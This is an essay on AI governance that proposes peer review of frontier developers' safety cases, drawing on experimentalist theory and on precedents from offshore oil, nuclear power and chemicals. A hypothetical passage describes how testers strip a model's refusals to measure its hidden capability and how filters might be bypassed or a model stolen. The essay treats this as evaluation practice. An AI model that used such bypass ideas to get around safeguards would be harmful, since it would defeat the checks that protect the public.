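# Comparing safety cases across frontier AI developers as a form of peer review

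## Safety cases, safety frameworks and what can be compared

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and aircraft for decades. Since 2024 some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have adopted safety cases or something close to them, each with its own way of arguing that a model is safe enough. Comparing those arguments could serve as a kind of peer review. The term comes here from experimentalist governance, not academic publishing. In that theory of rule-making, parties pursue a shared goal by different means, compare and answer for their results, and revise the common rules accordingly.

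### What a safety case contains

Writers on AI often borrow their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence. The ministry's guidance for equipment projects, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The main claim, called the objective, states what counts as safe enough. In the paper's example, the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that would together establish it, and the evidence supports those claims. The context states the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the system and how.

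The reader of a safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. A developer has not made a safety case if it shows only that it ran the best available tests or that the system's design follows a standard, because neither fact is a claim about the remaining risk.

British offshore oil is the standard example. On 6 July 1988, fires and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Until then, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991), inspectors had enforced the same rigid regulations on every installation. After a public inquiry, the government made regulations in 1992 that instead required each operator to submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*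 (1995), the operator had to show that it had adequate systems for managing safety and had cut the risk to personnel from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. Each case covered a single installation, and one company complained of having to write separate cases for identical ones. After 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully operate an installation without an accepted case.

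It is unclear how much good this did, despite the industry's enthusiasm. The regulator reported a substantial reduction in risk, but based this on risk figures from a limited number of the operators' own safety cases. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly changed how they managed safety, and most of the others credited the inquiry instead. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, though most practitioners think they do.

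### How the argument runs for an AI model

Two papers of 2024 brought the method to frontier AI. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments a developer could make, and Buhl and colleagues worked out how companies and regulators might use them. Three lines of argument have become common:

- Inability: the model cannot do the harm in any realistic setting.
- Control: the model might manage the harm if left unrestricted, but the safeguards around it prevent that.
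- Trustworthiness: the model could do the harm but reliably would not attempt it.

Clymer and colleagues add a fourth argument, deference, for much more powerful systems. People would judge the safety of these systems by asking other AI systems they already had reason to trust. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models improve. Inability is the easiest argument to support with tests and the first to fail as capabilities grow.

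*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument in detail. Its top claim is that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. The paper divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists the easiest ways the model could help someone do damage, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one scenario, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. The argument is that if the model cannot help with the easiest scenarios, it probably cannot help with harder ones.

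Developers cannot run the real attack as a test, so they use substitute tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. The safety case then ultimately rests on specific evidence, for example that the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline on a set of exercises in finding software flaws.

Each step down from the top claim depends on a further assumption: that the list of scenarios is complete, that the exercises resemble real attacks, and that the testers elicited the model's full capabilities. The method cannot cover novel attacks, because no one can list them in advance, so for these the template relies on monitoring after release and a procedure for revising the case. Two developers could fill in this template with different attackers, exercises and baselines and both conclude that the risk is acceptable.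 A reader who had seen only one of the cases would struggle to tell whether it was the stricter one.

The idea of AI safety cases spread quickly. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, began a research programme on them in 2024 and has helped draft several templates. Google DeepMind (2025) made safety cases part of its release process, defining one as an "assessable argument" that severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level.

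Safety engineers have been more critical of AI safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method back to British nuclear regulation in 1965 and argue that the AI versions have lost an essential part of it. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and pre-release tests are only one step. AI safety cases tend to begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe because nobody found it doing anything dangerous. This criticism fits the cyber template well but is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who describe the safety case as a living document that a developer starts during design and maintains after release.

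### Frameworks, cases and test results

A comparison of safety cases has to distinguish between a company's promise about its methods, its argument about a system, and the individual findings used in that argument. Discussions of AI safety often conflate the three.

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on how it will identify, assess and reduce severe risks from its models. Companies give these policies various names. Most exist because of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to voluntary commitments. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under the commitments, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA (2024), each company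 promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If the company could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model.

Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". The signatories also agreed to "contribute to and take into account emerging best practice". This is the closest the text comes to requiring them to learn from one another, and it includes no procedure for determining whose practice is best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, later counted twelve published frameworks, ten from the original sixteen signatories and one each from Magic and NVIDIA.

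A safety case concerns a particular system. Buhl and colleagues point out that it must confirm that the developer followed its framework and explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm, and some lower levels that call for lighter measures. If Google assesses that a model has reached none of these levels, it treats the risk as acceptable. If the model has reached a critical level, staff must write a safety case, and an internal body must accept it before external release. Google therefore requires a written case roughly when an inability argument no longer holds. Buhl and colleagues would want that case to defend Google's choice of thresholds, but Google sets them in the framework instead.

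Developers seldom publish a document called a safety case. The closest document they often publish is a risk report, in which they argue that the risk from a particular model or activity is at a stated level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to one every three to six months. Each report must describe how Anthropic's models could cause catastrophe, the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic may redact the public version. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomed the added transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on the company's own account of itself.

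Even these two documents are hard to compare. Google's safety case supports a decision about one model that has reached a critical level, while Anthropic's report covers every model it has publicly deployed on a given date. The companies also judge acceptability differently. For misuse, Google may consider what other companies' models already make possible, so a release that adds little to existing danger counts as less risky. Anthropic promises to report the absolute risk for each threat and then weigh it against benefits. Goemans and colleagues leave benefits out of their template because, in their view, someone else should already have counted them when setting the acceptable level of risk.

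A test result, such as the share of hacking exercises a model solved, is evidence that means little for safety on its own. The safety case has to explain which attackers matter, how the exercises relate to real attacks and what score would be worrying.

Most existing comparisons cover frameworks or test results and leave out the argument connecting them, mostly for practical reasons. The Seoul commitments produced a batch of public policies with similar headings, and scores are easy to tabulate. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, identifies what the companies' policies share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the frameworks of twelve developers and finds many commitments too vague to predict what a company would do. Comparing frameworks can show which company has promised more, but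 it cannot establish that any model is safe. A ranking of models by test score doesn't show whether a developer drew the right conclusion from its score.

### Why goal-based regulation needs comparison

The offshore regulations of 1992 are goal-based, meaning that the authority sets the aim and the company chooses how to meet it. The alternative is to prescribe specific tests or safeguards. Buhl and colleagues favour the goal-based approach for frontier AI, with some fixed rules alongside it, because the technology changes faster than rules can and developers hold most of the expertise. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, which is another reason for caution about fixed rules.

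Letting developers choose how to meet a safety goal makes the regulator's job harder. The regulator has to decide whether the argument in a safety case is good enough, which is more difficult than checking whether a valve required by a rulebook is present. *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, a conference paper on the Ministry of Defence's goal-based standard, calls the sufficiency of evidence one of the most subtle questions in building a safety argument. Anthropic acknowledges the same difficulty in its own policy, noting that one company's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

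A regulator who sees one safety case at a time has little to judge it by. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reports that the UK offshore regulator received 215 cases for existing installations and designs, all but one by the deadline. With that many cases, an assessor can notice when one operator has ignored a hazard that most others have addressed. If a safeguard already works on one platform, that is also a strong reason to think it practicable on another. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and they do not submit their cases together to a single office.

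Regulators would find it hard to judge safety cases without comparing them. One alternative is a numerical limit on risk. Goemans and colleagues considered this but chose a qualitative threshold, because they thought nobody could yet reliably measure whether a frontier model meets a numerical one. Another is for regulators to rely on their own experts, but Buhl and colleagues warn that regulators may build up less independent expertise when they no longer have to specify adequate practices themselves. Comparison still yields only a relative judgement, so it will not reveal a danger that every developer has missed.

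Researchers also disagree about what should happen once a comparison shows that one practice is better. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators use safety cases to identify good practice and then turn it into precise rules for later systems of similar capability, while still treating newer systems more flexibly. Clymer and colleagues likewise want to turn safety cases into standards where appropriate. Feakins and colleagues object that this undercuts the flexibility that safety cases are meant to provide. The offshore managers surveyed in 1995 had a similar worry. Their most common fear about the new regime was that the detailed regulations introduced to support it would gradually bring back prescription. The objection is strongest at the frontier, where a rule could lock in a poor method, and much weaker where a risk is well understood and one developer already has a safeguard that the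 others lack.

Four kinds of comparison now exist for frontier AI: industry reports and side-by-side readings of company policies; external ratings; joint testing by government institutes or by rival developers; and reviews by outsiders with access to unpublished evidence. For each, the question is whether it changes a required standard or only describes what developers already do. A required standard is a practice that a developer must follow under a law, a regulator's decision or a code with legal effect.

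## What experimentalist theory asks of peer review

Experimentalist governance began as a description of how the European Union makes rules. Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, found a similar pattern in fields as different as telecommunications, drug approval and employment policy. EU institutions and member states agreed on a broad aim and let each country pursue it in its own way. Each country had to report its results and defend them to the others, and what they learned could change the aim. Frontier AI developers, whose safety cases differ, are in a comparable position.

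### The definition

Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, define this kind of governance by four elements:

1. Central and local bodies, together with outsiders who have a stake, set common goals and ways of measuring progress. Both are provisional.
2. The local bodies have broad discretion over how to pursue the goals.
3. In return, they report regularly on their performance and take part in a peer review, which compares their results with those of others using different means to the same ends.
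4. The participants periodically revise the goals, the measures and the decision-making procedures in response to the review.

For frontier AI, the local bodies would be the developers. The centre could be a regulator, a network of government institutes or an industry association.

The EU's water law of 2000 shows how the elements work together. It replaced seven detailed directives with one broad goal, "good water status" by 2015, and left the Commission and member states to work out how to judge that status as they went. National water officials then created a forum the law had not mentioned, where working groups shared information and drafted non-binding guidance.

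A local body gets discretion on the condition that it reports on its work and submits to peer review. In ordinary administration, a legislature writes a rule and then checks whether an agency has followed it. This works only if somebody knows in advance what the agency ought to do. If the agency has to find the right method itself, its experience may show that the rule was wrong, and checking its conduct against the rule proves little. Sabel and Zeitlin therefore want the local body to justify its choices to people who can judge them. They quote a study of EU policy by Nicolaides and colleagues, who argue that only peers know enough to evaluate the explanation.

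The definition describes functions that many different institutions could perform. A meeting called a peer review may not meet the definition, while a licensing procedure might meet most of it.

### Favourable conditions and the penalty default

Sabel and Zeitlin think experimentalism suits situations where policymakers recognise that they do not know how to reach their goals and nobody is powerful enough to impose a solution without regard for the others. De Burca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, add that the parties must not disagree about basic principles. The parties cannot set a common goal if they agree on too little, and they have no need to experiment if they already know enough to write and enforce comprehensive rules.

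Frontier AI easily meets the condition about uncertainty, but it meets the condition about power less clearly. No developer can impose its methods on its rivals, but a government could ban a model outright. The government would, however, struggle to write a good safety case on the developer's behalf.

A company has reasons to avoid review by its rivals, or to describe itself too favorably if it takes part. Sabel and Zeitlin concede that peer review alone can fail, since participants may treat it as a formality, manipulate their information or ignore the recommendations. Their main remedy is the penalty default, a rule that takes effect if the parties fail to cooperate and is unattractive enough to make them do so.

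The idea comes from contract law. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a rule that most parties would not have chosen. If a seller is liable only for the foreseeable consequences of breaking the contract, a buyer who would suffer unusual losses has a reason to mention them beforehand instead of keeping that information private.

Sabel and Zeitlin's example from regulation is the Florence electricity forum, which from 1998 brought national regulators, ministries, companies and consumer groups together twice a year to discuss how to build a single European electricity market. When the talks risked stalling, the European Commission threatened to use its powers under competition law, and the prospect of new legislation added to the pressure. The pressure worked especially well in the dispute over charges for sending power across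 borders, where the parties feared what solution might be imposed.

The Commission could not have written good electricity rules by itself. Because competition law deals with individual cases after the event, it was a clumsy substitute for detailed regulation and an effective threat. Sabel and Zeitlin call this a penalty default, as distinct from ordinary bargaining under the threat of regulation, in which the state could impose a tolerable solution if the talks failed. In frontier AI, the equivalent might be a crude legal limit that every developer would dislike more than answering to its rivals.

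### Five tests for a comparison

Sabel and Zeitlin did not write a checklist for comparing AI developers. The five tests below are an interpretation of their definition, adapted to safety cases:

1. Shared goals and measures: the developers pursue the same stated safety goal and measure their progress in ways that allow comparison.
2. Regular comparable reports: each developer reports on a schedule and covers the same matters as the others.
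3. Review that can question the developer: reviewers can challenge the argument and ask for more evidence, and the developer has to answer.
4. A duty to adopt the better practice or explain why not: a developer cannot simply ignore a finding that a rival's method is better.
5. Revision of the common rules: the results change the goals, measures or required standards that apply to everyone.

There is no test for local discretion, because developers already choose their own methods. There is also none for the penalty default, which De Burca and colleagues treat as a frequent accompaniment to experimentalist governance. It provides a reason to cooperate with any form of review.

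The duty to adopt or explain requires the most interpretation because the four-part definition does not mention it. It follows from Sabel and Zeitlin's view that accountability means justifying one's choices to others in a comparable situation. Under EU telecommunications law, for example, the Commission could recommend how national regulators should apply the rules, and any regulator that didn't follow a recommendation had to explain why.

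A peer review differs from a published survey because it imposes a duty to adopt or explain and leads to revised common rules. A survey could use common measures, appear every year and put questions to the companies, but nobody would have to act on it. Under that duty, a developer that has fallen behind must change its practice or give reasons that its rivals can examine. Revising the common rules also makes one company's improvement the starting point for all companies, including those founded after the review.

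The EU's workplace safety agency in Bilbao, founded in 1994, worked much like a survey, collecting information from national authorities and circulating it among them. Sabel and Zeitlin cite research by Smismans, in which one interviewee said that national representatives wanted their own country's position presented correctly and had hardly any interest in the other countries' reports. Governments were also reluctant to disclose bad practice because they feared the Commission would use it against them in court. AI developers could become just as guarded if a candid report exposed them to punishment. A penalty default avoids some of this problem because it punishes refusal to cooperate rather than the contents of an honest report.

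### An invented example: developers A and B

Suppose two developers are each about to release a model. Developer A argues that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. Developer B concedes that its model could help somewhat, and relies on safeguards such as filters that block dangerous questions and answers. A survey would list A's model as below the danger threshold and B's as above it with safeguards in place. Most readers would conclude that A's model was safer.

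A peer review would need a goal that both companies accept, perhaps that releasing a model should not make it noticeably easier for someone without laboratory training to produce a dangerous pathogen. It would also need a measure that suits both arguments. A has tested what its model can do and B has tested how well its filters hold, so nobody can compare their existing results. One common measure would be the share of steps in a harmless laboratory exercise that novices complete with the model's help, compared with the share they complete using only an internet search. Each developer would report both shares for every major release, with the safeguards on and with them off.

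In the first round of reports, novices using only the internet complete 20% of the steps. With A's model they complete 22%, whether or not its safeguards are on. With B's model they complete 21% with the safeguards on and 45% with them off.

The reviewers, who include specialists from B, ask how A turned its safeguards off. A explains that it removed its filters but tested a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. B had retrained its model to stop refusing before the test. A's low score may therefore reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. When A repeats the exercise using B's method, its score rises to 40%. A's model is nearly as capable as B's, and an attacker who got around the refusals would face few other obstacles.

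B's filters work only while the model stays on B's own servers, so specialists from A ask in turn what would happen if someone stole the model. They also ask how long B's testers spent trying to get past the filters. B gave its testers two days, while A gives outside testers six weeks.

Both companies now have to adopt the better practice or explain why not. A's inability argument no longer holds, so it must add safeguards or justify releasing the model without them. It might argue that it will offer the model only to a few vetted laboratories. B must extend its testing or provide evidence that testing for the additional weeks would find nothing new.

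The shared standard then changes for every developer. An inability argument now counts only if the developer has tested a version of the model that does not refuse. An argument from safeguards must address theft and include a minimum period of attack by outside testers. The goal could change too. Once every new model gives novices substantial help before safeguards are added, reviewers might pay more attention to how much the models help trained biologists.

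The review succeeds here because the two companies happened to test differently. If both had tested models that still refused, their results would have agreed closely and nobody would have seen a problem. The example also assumes that A would let a competitor's staff examine an unreleased model, which it would have strong commercial reasons to resist.

### Experimentalism applied to AI

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, applies Sabel and Zeitlin's theory to the EU's AI Act. Crum doubts many observers' expectation that the Act would become a template for the world, as the EU's data protection law had, because the harms of AI are so uncertain and the Act mostly lays down procedures, leaving the detailed standards for later. The Act also combines two regulatory strategies. National authorities do most of the supervision of high-risk uses, while a central office in Brussels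 oversees general-purpose models, and one approach may eventually displace the other. Crum expects governments to watch one another's efforts and copy selectively.

The peers in Crum's account are governments. Developers document their choices for regulators and help write a code of practice, but they do not review one another. Selective copying is also weaker than the process in the 2011 definition, because a government that ignores a better foreign practice does not have to explain why.

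Other proposals also emphasize learning. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, want the rules for generative AI to evolve with the technology, and list capture of the regulator by industry as a risk. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) builds on "new governance", a body of theory in which governments set the goals and use industry's expertise to reach them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies, overseen by government, develop standards and audits for frontier developers. Government would place few restrictions on their methods, and competition between the bodies would reveal which methods worked. Competition would thus fill much of the role that Sabel and Zeitlin give to peer review. But if developers can choose which body oversees them, they may choose the most lenient one.

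### Power and conflicts of interest

De Burca and colleagues' main example of experimentalism is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It took effect in 1989 with an initial timetable for cutting these chemicals, and the parties were to reassess that timetable every four years. Committees of users, regulators and standard-setters visited plants, explored substitutes and allowed exemptions for essential uses. In the early years, the threat of trade sanctions helped to make countries comply.

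Sabel and David Victor later proposed a similar approach to climate change. In a reply in Boston Review, Alyssa Battistoni argued that the ozone treaty had worked because the main producers of CFCs, the chemicals that damage ozone, could make more money from the cleaner substitutes. CFC production was worth about $2.2 billion in 1987, while the oil and gas industry had revenues of about $2.5 trillion in 2019. Battistoni sees no reason to expect good faith from an industry that regards climate action as a threat to its existence. In her view, better institutions cannot substitute for confronting the industry's power.

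The force of this objection depends on how much a developer would lose by adopting a better practice. In the example above, A loses little by copying B's method of testing. If proper safeguards delayed its main product for six months while its rivals went ahead, A would have a strong reason to dispute the finding. Experimentalists can reply that a penalty default exists to deal with such cases. But somebody has to be able and willing to impose it, and De Burca and colleagues concede that experimentalism will probably be unworkable if key parties are reluctant and nobody can threaten them. Battistoni's point therefore stands wherever governments lack the power or the will to act against developers.

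Sabel and Zeitlin suggest that their model can make government more democratic. Fossum (2012) replies, in *Reflections on experimentalist governance*, that nobody can properly assess this without paying more attention to representation. The same concern applies to AI, because the people a biological attack would harm are not peers of companies A and B, which could settle on a standard that suited them both.

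Sabel and Zeitlin argue that peer review forces experts to defend their choices in public, which gives outsiders better material for challenging them, though they accept that the outcome need not be democratic. A later rejoinder to critics, *Experimentalism in the EU* (2012), links the spread of experimentalism to growing uncertainty, which affects how people should organise accountability and democracy. De Burca and colleagues go further and consider cooperation from civil society groups normally indispensable, but they warn that such groups may soften their criticism to keep their access to decision-makers. Giving outsiders seats would make it harder for A and B to protect each other, provided the outsiders did not depend on the companies' goodwill.

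### The open method of coordination

The EU has tried peer review with few sanctions, and the results were modest. At a Lisbon summit in March 2000, European leaders adopted the "open method of coordination" for subjects such as poverty and, later, pensions, where national systems differed too much for a uniform law. The EU would set guidelines, timetables and indicators. Each country would turn these into a national plan, and the others would review its progress.

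Countries also held seminars, also called peer reviews, at which a host presented one of its policies to around seven or eight other countries. The European Social Observatory and the Public Policy and Management Institute evaluated the seminars on social policy for the European Commission. Their report, *Analysis and Follow-up of Mutual Learning in the Context of Peer Review* (2012), covers all 58 held between 2004 and 2010 and examines ten in depth, using 171 interviews. The researchers found that a seminar had improved the host's policy in only two cases, Ireland and Norway, and both improvements were very modest. Fewer than half of the participants who gave feedback thought the seminars had contributed to policy debate at home. Nobody followed up on any of the ten, and later seminars on the same subject did not systematically draw on lessons from earlier ones.

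The discussions were better than this record suggests. Some hosts came to show off a successful policy and discovered that it was less impressive than they had thought. Outside organisations often raised the most critical points, and site visits let participants check the host's account. Questioning evidently changed officials' views, though governments seldom acted differently as a result.

A defender of experimentalism could say that these seminars had no duty to adopt or explain and no reliable way to revise the common rules, so their weak results only show why both are necessary. This defence is plausible, but it risks excusing every failure as an incomplete experiment. In 2007, Sabel and Zeitlin themselves presented the open method as showing most clearly how experimentalist rule-making revises itself. They declined to assess how effective the new EU institutions were because the evidence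 was too limited, and De Burca and colleagues did not set out to evaluate success either. The case for experimentalism in these works rests more on its design than on measured results.

Stricter duties could also hinder experimentation. SIEPS's *Recalibrating the Open Method of Coordination* (2010), based on an extensive literature review, found that the method had a mixed record and concluded that targets, prescriptions and monitoring from above had hindered experimentation. Letting developers decline a rival's practice if they explain why is a compromise that preserves some room to experiment, but it would achieve little if reviewers accepted any explanation.

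### When one failure could be catastrophic

Learning from experience is a poor strategy if the first bad experience kills thousands of people. In some of Sabel and Zeitlin's own cases, reform followed serious harm. The EU set up its food safety authority in 2002, after scandals over mad cow disease and dioxin, and it also reorganised maritime safety in response to disasters. De Burca and colleagues doubt that experimentalism will thrive when the parties are in serious conflict over who gains and loses, no penalty default is available, and mistakes would be serious and irreversible. Frontier AI could plausibly meet all three conditions.

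Reviewers can, however, learn from evidence other than accidents. The reviewers of A and B found a serious flaw in A's safety case before release, without anyone having to attempt an attack. The parties to the Montreal Protocol also acted before they agreed on how large the danger was. This answers the objection only for dangers that developers know how to test for.

A four-year review cycle like the Montreal Protocol's would be far too slow for frontier AI, where several generations of models could appear between reviews. Developers would need to compare their safety cases before major releases, and reviewers would need a way to delay a release while a serious question remained open.

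A provisional rule can still be mandatory, as the Montreal rules were even though the parties revised them frequently. AI developers could likewise be required to meet the current standard while reviewers consider a better one. Fixed prohibitions would cover the few outcomes too severe to learn from by trial and error.

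## Evidence from peer review in other industries

The EU's seminars on social policy seldom changed what governments did. Companies in hazardous industries have also compared their practices, sometimes with much more to lose than those governments if they ignored the results. Four especially informative cases are nuclear power and chemicals in the United States, offshore oil in Norway, and forest certification, in which rival schemes set standards for responsibly produced timber. Only the chemical industry allows a proper comparison between companies inside and outside a scheme, and its scheme did not work.

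### US nuclear power

After the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety across the industry. They feared for their survival. Utilities can generate electricity in other ways, so one more accident could have led the government to close every nuclear plant. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote the head of Detroit Edison telling other chief executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Much of their account of INPO comes from a 1994 history by Joseph Rees.

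The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects plants with teams that include staff from other operators. The teams examine the knowledge of the plant's staff, the condition of its equipment, its procedures and its management. INPO then briefs the company's chief executive with its managers in the room. By 2010 INPO had carried out more than 1,200 of these reviews, an average of over 16 per plant.

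INPO also gives numerical grades, with one as the best. At an annual meeting, its president shows the grades to all the chief executives behind closed doors. One chief executive, who called this "management by embarrassment", told Rees that executives whose companies scored one received praise and a plaque, while those whose companies scored four or five sat uneasily through a frank discussion of their problems.

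Poor performers may also pay more for insurance. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), written by a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the things that make operators accountable. Insurers refer to INPO's best practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

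The public does not see the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' (INPO) reports on nuclear plants. At first INPO sent each report to the whole industry, hoping to shame the worst performers. The industry's chief executives were nervous about the risks of such reports, and INPO's staff began to soften the wording. INPO then switched to sending each report only to the plant's owner. INPO's chief executive told a federal commission in 2010 that this change had made discussions of problems more candid.

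Only the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can close a plant, but INPO can be very persistent, as it was at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Its reviewers found managers there unwilling to enforce standards, and a year later they found serious problems again. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, and met the company's leaders privately. The next review still found many faults. INPO then formed an industry panel, whose harsh criticism eventually led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement. The new managers carried out INPO's reforms, and the plant became safer and more reliable.

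The regulator's power helps to explain why operators listen to INPO. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that INPO has twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO also influences the NRC, so practices that operators first recommended to one another can become required standards. Taylor and Wolak cite commentators who say that the NRC often adopts INPO's standards as its own, and a former NRC official told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. INPO also wrote a section of *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which the NRC prepared for other countries to review under an international convention on nuclear safety.

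This close relationship carries a risk. The NRC's chair has justified plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If the NRC became a weaker threat, operators would have less reason to heed INPO.

American nuclear plants have performed better since 1979. The usual measure is the capacity factor, the electricity a plant produces in a year as a share of the most it could produce. Owners almost always run nuclear plants when they can because they are so cheap to run, so a low capacity factor usually means something has gone wrong. The average for all American plants rose from less than 50% in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010. The risk of an unplanned shutdown fell after Three Mile Island, and it fell most at the plants where it had been highest. INPO's own index of safety and performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004. The country has had no major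 nuclear accident since Three Mile Island.

How much of this INPO caused is much harder to say. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that in concentrated industries nearly every company tends to join such a scheme at the same time, which leaves nobody to compare the members with. Other things changed as well:

- The NRC revised its own oversight after the accident.
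- Ownership became more concentrated. In 1991, 101 utilities had a stake in a nuclear plant; by about 2012, ten utilities owned more than 70% of capacity, and experienced operators ran plants for others.
- Some state regulators began to reward owners for producing more electricity. In 1988, for example, California fixed a price for power from the Diablo Canyon plant that was well above its running costs.
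- New wholesale markets gave many owners a similar incentive.

Unplanned shutdowns were also becoming rarer before INPO existed, although the decline sped up afterwards. Camacho reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. That finding depends on separating INPO's influence from everything else that changed. Peach Bottom is only one plant, but it provides more direct evidence because we can trace each step from the criticism to the new management. Even there, the NRC's power to close the plant may have influenced the outcome.

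### The chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the American chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

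Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies what to set up but let them choose their own targets. King and Lenox observe that a company could have met the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association did not require an outside check. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but at the time of the study it had never done so.

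The association held thousands of meetings and other forums a year, where companies discussed problems and leading firms could find and help those that lagged. If sharing good practice were enough to change conduct, Responsible Care should have reduced pollution.

King and Lenox tested this with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were members of Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 were by 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.

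King and Lenox also had to account for larger facilities polluting more and some products being dirtier to make. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit. A facility's score depended on the gap between its actual emissions and this estimate. They averaged the scores across each company's facilities, giving larger ones more weight, and then measured how much the company improved from one year to the next.

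Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than other companies. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that controls for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That method can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that membership had not helped than that it had done harm.

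Pollution across the industry fell by nearly half in these years, after adjusting for toxicity. But the improvement sped up after 1990 only among companies outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have contributed to this by drawing critics' attention to non-members.

A weakness of the study was that dirtier companies were more likely to join the programme, perhaps because they had more need to improve their reputations. Members might therefore have improved slowly because their pollution was harder to cut, regardless of the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this problem using data on 2,735 plants and 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001.

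The researchers looked for influences on a company's decision to join Responsible Care that would not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, if Dow Chemical faced local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining would become more attractive because it would have to do some of the work anyway. Its plant in Louisiana would then enter the programme too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The researchers used differences of this kind, and others such as whether a company had belonged to the trade association before 1989, to estimate the effect of the programme separately from the effect of the kind of company that joined it.

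The study's main measure was pollution intensity, the toxicity-weighted air pollution from a plant divided by its number of employees. On average, membership made no statistically significant difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. When the effect was allowed to vary between periods, members' pollution intensity was about 7 to 9% higher than that of comparable plants. Across all plants, pollution intensity was falling by about 6% a year, so an increase of that size would have cancelled more than a year's progress.

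The evidence that Responsible Care produced no worthwhile reduction in pollution is stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse. Members looked about 20% worse before the researchers corrected for which companies joined, but the main corrected estimates were only 3 to 5% worse and could have been due to chance. The most favourable end of the range was a reduction of only 2%, and the researchers found a significant reduction at only about 1% of participating plants.

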